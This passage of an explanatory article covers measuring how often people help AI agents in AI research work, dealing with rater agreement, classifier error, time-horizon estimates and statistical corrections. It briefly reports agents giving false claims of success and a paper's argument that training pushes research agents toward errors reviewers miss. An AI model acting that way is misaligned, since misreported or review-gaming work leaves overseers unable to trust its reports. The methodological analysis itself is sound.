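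The company also has to choose between labelling more tasks and having more people label each task. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice with a simulator of human raters. They based the simulator on five real datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, and tried thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget. About 1,000 labels were often enough to compare two models reliably, but only with the right balance between the number of tasks and the number of people per task.

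The best balance between the number of examples and the number of raters per example depends on the question. The researchers recommend many examples with a few raters each to measure how often a model matches the majority label, but fewer examples with more than ten raters each to capture how widely people's opinions differ. The usual three to five raters often weren't enough to capture those differences.

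For a yes-or-no label such as "helped", a company with a budget of 1,000 labels should therefore have two people label each of 500 tasks. To learn whether its staff understand "leads" on Epoch AI's scale the same way, it would do better to have ten people label each of 100 tasks. The advice may not transfer exactly, because whether a user corrected an agent is closer to a matter of fact than whether something is offensive, which people can reasonably disagree about.

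### Why raw agreement can mislead

Reporting only how often the classifier and people agree can be misleading, because agreement can be high even if the classifier is nearly useless, as in this hypothetical sample of 1,000 short tasks.

| | People: helped | People: unaided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: helped | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Classifier: unaided | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

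The classifier's labels match the human labels on 910 tasks (91%), but it identified only 5 of the 50 tasks in which a human helped, a sensitivity of 10%. Agreement is high because most short tasks need no help, so two raters who mark nearly everything "unaided" will usually agree regardless of what they read.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the same kind of calculation as the earlier measure of two models' shared mistakes. Chance agreement is what would arise if both raters handed out their labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did:

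kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, the classifier and people each label 5% of tasks "helped". By chance, they would both choose "helped" 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%) and both choose "unaided" 90.25% of the time (95% × 95%), so they would agree on 90.5% of tasks. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, which is barely better than chance.

The classifier's overall intervention rate in this sample is exactly right, but only because its 45 false alarms and 45 misses cancel out. Matching totals are therefore poor evidence that a classifier works. If people helped with 20% of tasks and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier's measured rate would be only about 6%.

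Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. Kumari reports that a model tested on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark for judging AI safety research proposals, agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That would give a kappa of 0.2 if the model had to choose between two equally common answers, and 0.5 if there were five.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with how common help is. A classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.75 if half of all tasks had help, but 0.41 if only 5% did. If short tasks involve help less often than long ones, a company that compares kappa for the two groups could wrongly conclude that its classifier is less accurate on short tasks. Kappa is most useful for comparing pairs of human labellers on the same tasks, or for identifying a misleadingly high agreement rate. Companies should report it alongside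 sensitivity and specificity.

### Anthropic's check of its index

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings for the R&D Automation Index with ratings from its staff. Claude and staff chose the same automation level 59% of the time, compared with 35% for pairs of staff. Claude and staff were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

These results partly support using Claude as a rater. They indicate that gross errors, such as rating work that people did by hand as led by AI, are unlikely. They also suggest that Claude's ratings are closer to a typical staff member's than another staff member's would be. Replacing one human rater with Claude would probably not have made the ratings more erratic.

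But the staff labels are an unreliable reference, because two people choose different levels 65% of the time. When Claude matches one person, it often disagrees with another. Some of the disagreement among staff may come from vague boundaries in the scale, and some from staff knowing different parts of the work. In either case, a match with one person is weak evidence that Claude chose the right level.

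Having more people rate each task would make the reference label less noisy. Suppose 44% of staff would put each task at one level, 28% at the level above and 28% at the level below. Two staff members would agree 35% of the time, the same rate as at Anthropic. A single rating would match the most common choice 44% of the time, while the median of five independent ratings would match it about 72% of the time. But a median can't correct a misunderstanding that most of the staff share.

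The three percentages are also hard to reconcile. Staff ratings matched Claude's 59% of the time and were one level away 38% of the time. If staff rated independently and the tasks were similar in both comparisons, two staff members would agree least often when every task had the same split, with 19% of ratings one level above Claude's and 19% one level below. Even then, they would agree at least 42% of the time (0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19²), more than the reported 35%.

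Chance could explain the gap if the number of staff pairs was small. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on 35% would be about 13 points. The two comparisons may have covered different tasks, or two people may have had different examples of the same kind of work in mind. Staff may also have seen Claude's rating or evidence before giving their own, which would have inflated the 59% through anchoring. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these explanations apply, so an agreement study needs to report the number of ratings and what the raters could see.

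The 97% is the least informative of the three results. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that over 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, so a rater who put everything at AL3 without reading it would be within one level of Claude's rating for all of that work and for everything at AL2.

Agreement within one level is also almost useless for checking the boundary between AL3 and AL4, which determines the headline figure. In the hypothetical example below, people and a judge rate the same 100 tasks.

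| | People: AL2 | People: AL3 | People: AL4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: AL2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Judge: AL3 | 0 | 39 | 5 | 44 |
| Judge: AL4 | 0 | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| Total | 10 | 64 | 26 | 100 |

The judge is within one level of people on every task and matches them exactly on 70%, which is better than Claude's 59%. Yet it puts 46% of tasks at AL4, while people put 26% there. If the company asks only whether each task reached AL4, the judge's sensitivity is 81% (21 out of 26), but its specificity is only 66% (49 out of 74).

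A check of the index should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for AL4, based on a sample with many tasks near the boundary. It should also report how often Claude rated tasks higher than staff did, and how often lower. If both were equally common at the boundary, the errors would largely cancel in the total. If Claude's ratings there were usually higher, the share would be below 26% by the staff's standard.

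More detailed questions would show where the disagreement comes from. METR recommended finer response options for Anthropic's surveys of how staff use its models, and the same change would help here. Raters could record separately how broad the request was, who made the decisions and who assembled the result. If they disagree only about who made the decisions, that part of the scale needs a clearer rule.

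### Checking labels against recorded events

Researchers can check some labels against telemetry, the data that software records automatically. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found code changes in the telemetry for more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. Telemetry covers every session and doesn't share the classifier's biases, and checking against it costs far less than human labelling.

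The result is good evidence that the classifier rarely labels a session as coding when it is not. But it measures precision, so it does not show how many sessions with code changes the classifier put in another category. The evidence is also stronger if code changes are rare in the other categories. If 85% of all sessions changed some code, labels assigned at random would have 85% precision.

Telemetry can also provide evidence of success. Anthropic had one classifier judge whether each session succeeded and another look for evidence, such as passing tests, explicit approval from the user, or commits (saved changes to a project) that matched the work. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the first classifier judged it successful and the second found at least one hard sign of success. Among users whose expertise Claude rated as intermediate or higher, 28% to 33% of sessions were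 verified successes, while the first classifier judged 91% to 92% at least partly successful.

This large gap does not mean the classifier was wrong about most sessions. Some were only partial successes, and others involved work that leaves no hard evidence, such as explaining how a program works, so a lack of hard evidence is only a weak sign of failure. Evidence can also depend on people's habits. Managers had slightly higher verified success rates than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

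Whether a company can check a label this way depends on how much interpretation the label requires.

| Label | Recorded event that can check it | What the event leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The session changed code | Lines added or deleted | Whether the change was any good |
| The task succeeded | Passing tests, a matching commit | Whether anyone later used the result |
| The user interrupted the agent | Interruption in the software's log | Whether the interruption helped |
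| The user refused an action | Entry in the permission log | Whether the refusal was a correction |
| The user took over | Edits that the agent did not make | Whether the user had always planned to do that part |
| The user corrected the agent | None, unless the user's message led to a visible change | Whether the message was a correction or a new request |
| The task would take a person six hours | None, unless a person did a similar task under timed conditions | Whether that person was typical |
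| AI led the work | None | Who made the decisions that mattered |

An autonomy figure depends mostly on the labels in the lower half of the table. A good result on code changes doesn't prove that a company's classifier recognises corrections. Telemetry can still reveal some help that the classifier missed. For example, if the log shows a refusal or a user's own edit in a task the classifier marked as unaided, a person should read the transcript.

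### What human labellers get wrong

Human labellers can agree and still be wrong, because they may apply the same faulty rule or overlook the same message in a long transcript. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as "ground truth", meaning the correct answer for each case. It instead reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. The reference model may make the same mistakes as the classifiers, and "the majority" could mean any share above half.

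Anthropic's concern is reasonable for questions about a whole session, such as how much expertise the user showed. It applies less to interventions, because labellers, like the judge, can assess one user message at a time, so a session with 12 user messages becomes 12 short questions. Anthropic still needs to check a few whole sessions, since a correction may refer to something the agent did hours earlier.

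The person who ran the task knows about conversations and edits that the transcript doesn't contain, but their labels may be unreliable because people are poor judges of how much AI helped them. In a study in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. The study had only 16 developers and used older tools, so the size of the error may be different today.

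METR found other reasons for caution in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Questions that METR intended to be roughly equivalent also produced noticeably different answers. METR then examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

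Users can usually remember whether they edited a file or asked a colleague for advice. They are less reliable on how long the task would have taken without AI, or whether the agent would have managed alone, because both questions are about something that did not happen. A company should ask users what they did soon after the task, and leave the classification to labellers who follow the codebook. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers to estimate AI's effect on the value of people's work, since they may give less biased answers than the workers themselves.

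Labels for success have a further problem when the agent's work is research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using agents for AI safety research, argues that training pushes agents towards the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, because it rewards work that reviewers approve. Agents may also make errors that don't resemble human ones, which experienced reviewers wouldn't know to look for. If this is right, people will label some failed research as successful, and a classifier will be marked right for accepting that research and wrong for labeling it a failure.

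Companies can find some of the mistakes in the human labels by having people reread the tasks that the classifier labelled differently, this time with the classifier's reasons in view. But rereading only those tasks biases the result in the classifier's favour, because every changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement, while tasks that both the people and the classifier got wrong still count as correct. Companies should also have people reread an equally large random sample of the agreements, and publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from before and after the corrections.

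## How classifier errors change the reported figure

Suppose people helped with 600 of a company's 1,000 successful tasks, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The classifier finds help in 510 of the 600 helped tasks. It also reports help in 40 of the 400 unaided tasks, because it gets 10% of those wrong. The company therefore counts 550 tasks with help and publishes an intervention rate of 55%, although the true rate is 60%. (This example and the others in this section are hypothetical, except where they use a named company's figures.)

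The same calculation works for any rates:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the true intervention rate, *q* is the rate the company reports, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The first term of the sum is the help the classifier finds, and the second is its false alarms.

| True rate | Reported rate, sensitivity 85% | Reported rate, sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 13% |
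| 20% | 25% | 22% |
| 40% | 40% | 34% |
| 60% | 55% | 46% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% |

Specificity is 90% in both columns. With a sensitivity of 85%, the reported rate is correct only when the true rate is 40%, because misses and false alarms then cancel out. Below 40%, false alarms outnumber misses, so the agents look less autonomous than they are, and above 40% the opposite happens. A company that uses one classifier for all tasks may therefore understate its agents' autonomy on ten-minute fixes and overstate it on day-long projects.

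Classifier errors also shrink differences in the reported rate. The reported rate changes by *Se* + *Sp* − 1 times the change in the true rate. That factor is 0.75 here, so a true fall from 70% to 50% appears as a fall from 62.5% to 47.5%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the reported rate stays the same whatever the true rate is. For example, a classifier with 30% sensitivity and 70% specificity would report 30% however often the agents needed help.

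### A trend without any change in the agents

Classifier errors cause more trouble when the classifier's accuracy changes over time, because the reported rate can then change even if the true rate doesn't. As agents take on longer work, their transcripts get longer, and a one-line correction is easier to miss among 300 steps than among 30. Suppose people help with 60% of successful tasks in both January and July, and specificity stays at 90%, but sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%. The reported rate falls from 55% to 46%. The company could then announce that its agents now complete most of their successful tasks alone, even though they received as much help as before.

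A real improvement could produce the same reported rates. If sensitivity had stayed at 85%, a fall in the true rate from 60% to 48% would also have lowered the reported rate from 55% to 46%. Freezing the judge and its prompt prevents changes caused by a new judge version, but it doesn't prevent this drop in sensitivity, which happened because the transcripts changed. The company has to measure sensitivity on July's transcripts as well as January's.

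Specificity could also fall, since a long session contains more messages that the judge might misclassify as help. These false positives would partly offset the loss of sensitivity in the reported figure, but specificity would have to fall to about 68% to offset it completely.

A large false trend of this kind requires a large change in the classifier's error rate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Suppose the true share had stayed at 23% and the classifier had made no mistakes in March. To produce the October figure, it would have had to mislabel as unaided successes about 30% of the tasks that agents had not completed on their own. Such a drastic decline in accuracy is possible in seven months, but a modest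 check against human labels would have revealed it.

A change in what researchers delegate is a more likely source of error in reading this trend. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI updated its methodology for the comparison, so the November results don't simply continue the September ones. A change in delegation can have a large effect. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% unaided success at OpenAI) and writing code that runs finished models (25%). If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall unaided success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if agents got no better at either.

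### Failures that the judge counts as successes

The intervention rate usually covers only successful tasks, so mistakes about which tasks succeeded affect it even if the classifier recognises help perfectly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks succeed, 360 of them with help, so the true rate is 60%. The classifier passes 95% of the real successes, with or without help, and 20% of the 400 failures. A quarter of the failures it passes had help. The reported rate is then 362 out of 650, or about 56%.

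| | Tasks the judge passes | Of these, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 570 | 342 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 650 | 362 |

The company reports 362 out of 650, or 55.7%. This rate is too low because the wrongly passed failures had help less often than the real successes did, which is plausible when users believed an agent's false claim of success. But some failures happen after the user has corrected the agent repeatedly. If three quarters of the wrongly passed tasks had help, the reported rate would be 61.8%, which is slightly too high.

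A different measure, the share of all tasks that succeed without help, comes out too high in both versions. The true share is 24%, but the company would report 28.8% in the first version and 24.8% in the second, because some unaided failures are counted as unaided successes.

A strict judge may reject a successful task because the agent needed rescuing and left a messier transcript. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the unaided successes, 70% of the helped ones and none of the failures. The intervention rate then comes out at 252 out of 480, or 52.5%, which makes the agents look more autonomous than they are. But the judge's strictness also lowers the measured share of all tasks that end in unaided success from 24% to 22.8%, which makes them look slightly less autonomous.

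Errors in judging success and errors in judging help also combine. If the judge in the table recognises help with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the company reports that people helped with 51.8% of successful tasks. If sensitivity is 70% and specificity is still 90%, it reports 43.4%, which is fewer than half, even though people helped with most of the successful tasks.

### Tasks the judge leaves out

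Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 successful tasks, finds human help in 440 of those 800, and abstains on the other 200. If the company leaves out the abstentions, it reports 55%. Even if all 800 labels are correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the 200 had help, to 64%, if all of them did. The range is always as wide as the share of tasks left out.

The extremes are unlikely, but hard-to-label sessions probably had more help than average. If 75% of the 200 tasks had help, the true rate would be 59%, so the published figure would overstate autonomy by 4 percentage points.

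The judge sometimes abstains because it can't determine whether the task succeeded, but the range of 44% to 64% still holds. Any of the 200 tasks that failed would drop out of the calculation, bringing the true rate closer to 55%.

These limits are useful for testing a claim about a majority, such as the "over half" that OpenAI reported after leaving out uncertain cases. If a company leaves out 20% of its tasks, its published rate has to exceed 62.5% to guarantee a majority of all tasks. If it leaves out 40%, the rate has to exceed 83%. The claim can still be true at a lower rate. With a published rate of 55% and 20% left out, it is true if more than 30% of the missing tasks had help, which seems a safe assumption for long and confusing sessions. Abstentions alone are therefore a weak reason to doubt OpenAI's "over half".

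### Mistaking AL3 for AL4

On a graded scale, most mistakes are between neighbouring levels. In Anthropic's index, 26% of the work is at AL4. Taking the share at AL3 and AL4 together as exactly 90%, suppose the judge mistakes 10% of the work at each of these levels for the other. If *x* is the true percentage at AL4, the judge correctly recognises 0.9*x* and adds a tenth of the work at AL3:

0.9*x* + 0.1 × (90 − *x*) = 26

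The solution is about 21%. Other error rates give different answers.

| The judge's mistakes | True share at AL4 if the judge reports 26% |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Confuses 10% of each level with the other | about 21% |
| Confuses 20% of each level with the other | about 13% |
| Rates 10% of AL3 work as AL4, makes no other mistakes | about 19% |
| Rates 20% of AL4 work as AL3, makes no other mistakes | 32.5% |

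Even when the error rates are equal, the errors don't cancel out, because there is much more work at AL3 than at AL4. With a true share of 21%, the judge wrongly moves about 7 percentage points of work up from AL3 and only 2 points down from AL4. Error rates of this size are possible, since Claude and Anthropic's staff differed by one level in 38% of comparisons.

Anthropic's February result of less than 1% at AL4 limits how large the upward error could have been that month. If 40% of the work was at AL3, the judge could have mistaken less than 2.5% of it for AL4. At the same error rate, the judge would have added less than 2 points to August's 26%. But the error rate may have risen, because most AL3 work may have been far from the boundary and easy to rate in February, while much of it may have been close to AL4 by August. Any check of work near the boundary should therefore use recent tasks.

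Scattered mistakes also affect the reported figure less than repeated ones. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time. If repairing failed training runs took up 5% of that time, and the classifier consistently rated this work AL4 instead of AL3, the reported figure would rise by 5 points. Dozens of mistakes on quick tasks might not change it.

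### Wrong time estimates

If the classifier misestimates how long a task would take a human, it can put the task in the wrong length group. Suppose a company has 800 short tasks with a true intervention rate of 30% and 200 long tasks with a true rate of 70%. The classifier puts 20% of the short tasks and 20% of the long tasks in the wrong group, and these errors don't depend on whether the agent had help.

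| | Short group | Long group |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that really are short | 640 | 160 |
| Tasks that really are long | 40 | 160 |
| True intervention rate for tasks of this length | 30% | 70% |
| Reported intervention rate | 32% | 50% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to less than 18. Nearly all of the change is in the long group, because short tasks are so common that those misclassified as long make up half of that group. Random errors in the time estimates therefore tend to make AI look more autonomous than it is on long tasks, which matter most for judging whether AI can do research alone.

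The errors may not be random. A judge that sees an agent struggle through 200 steps may conclude that the task was hard and estimate that a person would need eight hours, when one would be enough. Tasks where the agent got a lot of help would then be counted as long more often, which would exaggerate the gap in help between long and short tasks. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge estimate the time from the request and files before it sees what the agent did.

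A consistent error shifts the whole scale. If the classifier always estimates twice the real time, the tasks in its four-to-eight-hour group actually take two to four hours, and the agents appear to manage tasks twice as long as they really can.

### Which errors overstate autonomy

The direction of an error often depends on which tasks it affects, so the table gives the condition where there is one.

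| Error | How it makes the agents look |
|---|---|
| Missing human help | More autonomous |
| Reporting help that did not happen | Less autonomous |
| Passing failures that had less help than real successes | More autonomous |
| Passing failures that had more help than real successes | Less autonomous by the intervention rate, but more by the share of all tasks that end in unaided success |
| Rejecting mainly successes that had help | More autonomous by the intervention rate |
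| Rejecting mainly successes that had no help | Less autonomous |
| Leaving out tasks that had more help than average | More autonomous |
| Rating AL3 work as AL4 | More autonomous |
| Rating AL4 work as AL3 | Less autonomous |
| Overestimating the time a person would need | More autonomous |
| Underestimating the time a person would need | Less autonomous |

The list has about as many errors that raise the intervention rate as lower it, but three common ones usually lower it: help outside the transcript, false claims of success, and abstentions on long sessions. A reader who knows nothing else about a classifier should therefore suspect that its intervention rate for long tasks is too low. For short tasks, the rate is more likely to be too high, because people rarely help with them and even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

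### From a success chart to a time horizon

Readers often use an autonomy figure to calculate something else, and the classifier's errors carry over into that result. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made such a calculation from OpenAI's success chart in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he argued that AI systems are not about to improve themselves at a runaway pace.

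The chart showed that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam treated this as evidence about the agents' 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time. He put it at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026, with similar results for July alone, and compared it with three other estimates.

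| Source of the estimate | 80% time horizon | Multiple of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks | 3 hours | 12 |
| Extrapolation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 hours | 16 |
| The forecast *AI 2027*, for July 2026 | 11 hours | 44 |

The extrapolation uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each five-point rise in its index of general AI capability corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. Naam concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest, while acknowledging that the comparison isn't like for like.

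Classifier errors could have made the 15-minute figure too low. In the hypothetical example below, the classifier mislabels one in ten unaided successes as either failures or successes with help, and makes no other mistakes.

| Human time | True unaided success | Reported unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 64% |

The reported 80% horizon is 15 minutes, but the true one is 30 minutes. A small classifier error halves the horizon here because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The assumed fall of 9 percentage points each time task length doubles is close to the 11-point fall between OpenAI's two longest task groups in October, from 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

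Wrongly counting a task as an unaided success has less effect at the 80% threshold than missing a real one, because there are four unaided successes for every other task. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each kind takes 8 percentage points off the measured success rate and adds only 2, so equal error rates shorten an 80% horizon. They distort a 50% horizon much less, because the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out. Errors in the time estimates change the horizon by the same proportion, so if the classifier consistently estimates half the real time, the horizon is half as long as it should be.

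Mislabelled successes can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If the true 80% horizon were four hours, agents would complete about 80% of four-hour tasks alone, and more of the shorter ones. OpenAI reported 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks even in October, so its classifier would have had to miss over 40% of the unaided successes in that group. Some AI judges have missed that large a share in tests on web tasks. But OpenAI also reported 86% unaided success for the shortest tasks, so its classifier could hardly have missed more than 14% of the unaided successes there, and the share it missed would have had to rise sharply as tasks got longer.

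Differences between the two measures probably matter more than the classifier's errors. METR's agents work alone and have time to recover from a mistake, whereas an OpenAI researcher may step in before the agent can recover, and the task then doesn't count as an unaided success. The human times also differ. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for a specialist, a 15-minute task at OpenAI could correspond to as much as two and a half hours on METR's scale, which would reduce the multiple of 16 to 1.6.

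In the November article, Naam replied that the gap had become too large for this explanation. He put OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. The extrapolated benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, so dividing them by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam adjusted for why agents failed, but any outcomes the classifier mislabeled would need a separate correction. The benchmark horizons are also uncertain because they extend a rule of thumb beyond the models that METR has measured.

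Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This can be true even though unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March, because an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes depends almost entirely on short tasks. If the classifier misses a tenth of unaided successes, the reported success rate can't rise much above 90% however good agents become, so progress on short tasks is hard to see. Most of the improvement may also have been on longer tasks, which don't affect the 80% horizon until agents complete nearly all of them.

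Naam is probably right that agents work alone for much shorter stretches in real research than benchmark results suggest. But the ratios between the two are too uncertain to quote as measurements, because a plausible labelling error could halve them and a different definition of human time could remove most of the remaining difference.

By November, other people were using the inference as a premise in their arguments. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on Noahpinion, summarised Naam's first point as OpenAI data showing that AI can still automate only short chunks of AI research. The summary omits the 80% threshold, the uncertain cases that OpenAI left out and the classifier that supplied the labels. The threshold alone changes the conclusion, because OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October. Whether AI can automate such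 tasks depends on whether someone can check the results and discard the failures with little effort. Naam's other arguments, such as diminishing returns to research, don't depend on the success chart.

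## Correcting the figure with a labelled sample

Suppose a company's classifier finds human help in 55% of successful tasks. If the company knows how often the classifier is wrong, it can work back from the reported rate *q* to the true rate *p* by rearranging the formula that links them:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests that miss some cases of a disease and give some healthy people a positive result.

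With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the classifier would report help in 10% of tasks even if nobody had helped with any. Subtracting those 10 points from 55% leaves 45%. The classifier's errors also shrink every difference in the true rate to 70% of its real size, so the company divides by 0.7 and gets 64%. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%, the same steps give 30% ÷ 0.7, or 43%. A company that announced that people had helped with "over half" of its tasks would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. (Examples in this section are hypothetical unless they come from a named source.)

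A company can also check a claim about a majority by calculating what rate the classifier would report if the true rate were 50%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this approach, converting a threshold for the true rate into a threshold for the judge's reported rate. At a true rate of 50%, the first classifier would report 45% and the second 60%, so a reported 55% is above the first classifier's threshold but below the second's.

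### The margin of error

A company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Let *n* be the number of tasks the classifier labelled, *h* the number of tasks in which people found help, and *u* the number in which they found none. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *h* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *u*] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

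The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this number. The table shows how much each term in the square brackets contributes in the first case, with 2,000 classified tasks and 100 human labels in each class.

| Term | Where the uncertainty comes from | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* | The classifier labelled only a sample of tasks | 14% |
| *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *h* | Sensitivity comes from only 100 helped tasks | 73% |
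| (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *u* | Specificity comes from only 100 unaided tasks | 13% |

Dividing by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² then roughly doubles the total. The corrected estimate is 64%, plus or minus 8.4 percentage points, or about 56–73%. A company that ignored classifier error would report 55%, plus or minus 2 points, a range that does not include the corrected estimate.

Labelling more tasks with the classifier hardly helps. With a million classified tasks, the margin would still be 7.8 points. Doubling the human labels to 200 in each class would reduce it to 6.3. In the second case, where specificity is the weak point, the range is about 35–51%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the unaided tasks.

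Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for any score that a large language model (LLM) gives as a judge. They start with a small pilot sample, then collect more human labels for whichever class adds more uncertainty. In the first case, the sample under their rule would have about 127 helped tasks and 73 unaided ones, reducing the margin from 8.4 points to 7.9. However, a company can't tell which tasks had help until people have read them.

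Their interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data, because the simple formula is unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* likewise notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly, because it assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution. With 100 labels per class, adding the imaginary successes and failures changes little, and the interval in the first case becomes 56–74%.

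Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true scores. The corrected 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at the few scores where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, the corrected intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

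### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100%, because the classifier then flags help about as often in unaided tasks as in helped ones. If both are 60%, the correction changes a measured rate of 55% to 75%, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. If they add up to exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero.

The estimate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% reports help in 8% of short tasks. The formula gives a true rate of −3%, because even if none of the tasks had involved help, the classifier would be expected to report it in about 10% of them. Either chance lowered the reported rate or the specificity on these tasks is above 90%. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests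 to achieve target specificity*. A company that does so should still publish the original number, since an impossible estimate may mean the error rates are wrong.

Estimates of rare outcomes are especially sensitive to specificity. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. However, the standard error was 3.7 points, so a simple 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. An intervention rate for ten-minute fixes has the same problem if people checked only a few dozen unaided tasks.

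Correcting a figure with error rates from other tasks or an earlier period can be worse than not correcting it. In the earlier example of longer transcripts, the reported rate fell from 55% in January to 46% in July, although the true rate stayed at 60%. If the company corrects both figures with January's error rates, it gets 60% for January and 48% for July, so the false fall grows from 9 points to 12.

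Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, the gap grew to 33 points, and the entire 95% interval put Gemma behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, and the shared error rates did not account for this. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false result, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. This is another reason to measure the judge's error rates again whenever the agent changes.

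A correction can only make the classifier's figure match the human labels, including any mistakes in them. If people helped with 64% of tasks but the labellers notice only 90% of those cases, the corrected rate will settle near 58%, however many tasks they read. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat human judgements as the truth and assume that labellers have resolved any disagreements.

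### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. For an intervention rate, it takes four steps:

1. The classifier labels 2,000 tasks and finds help in 55%.
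2. The company draws another 200 tasks at random from the same pool, and both people and the classifier label them.
3. For each of the 200, the company subtracts the classifier's label from the human one, counting help as 1 and no help as 0. A missed case gives +1, a false alarm −1 and agreement 0.
4. The company adds the average difference to the 55%.

| 200 random tasks | People: helped | People: unaided | Total |
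|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: helped | 97 | 7 | 104 |
| Classifier: unaided | 25 | 71 | 96 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

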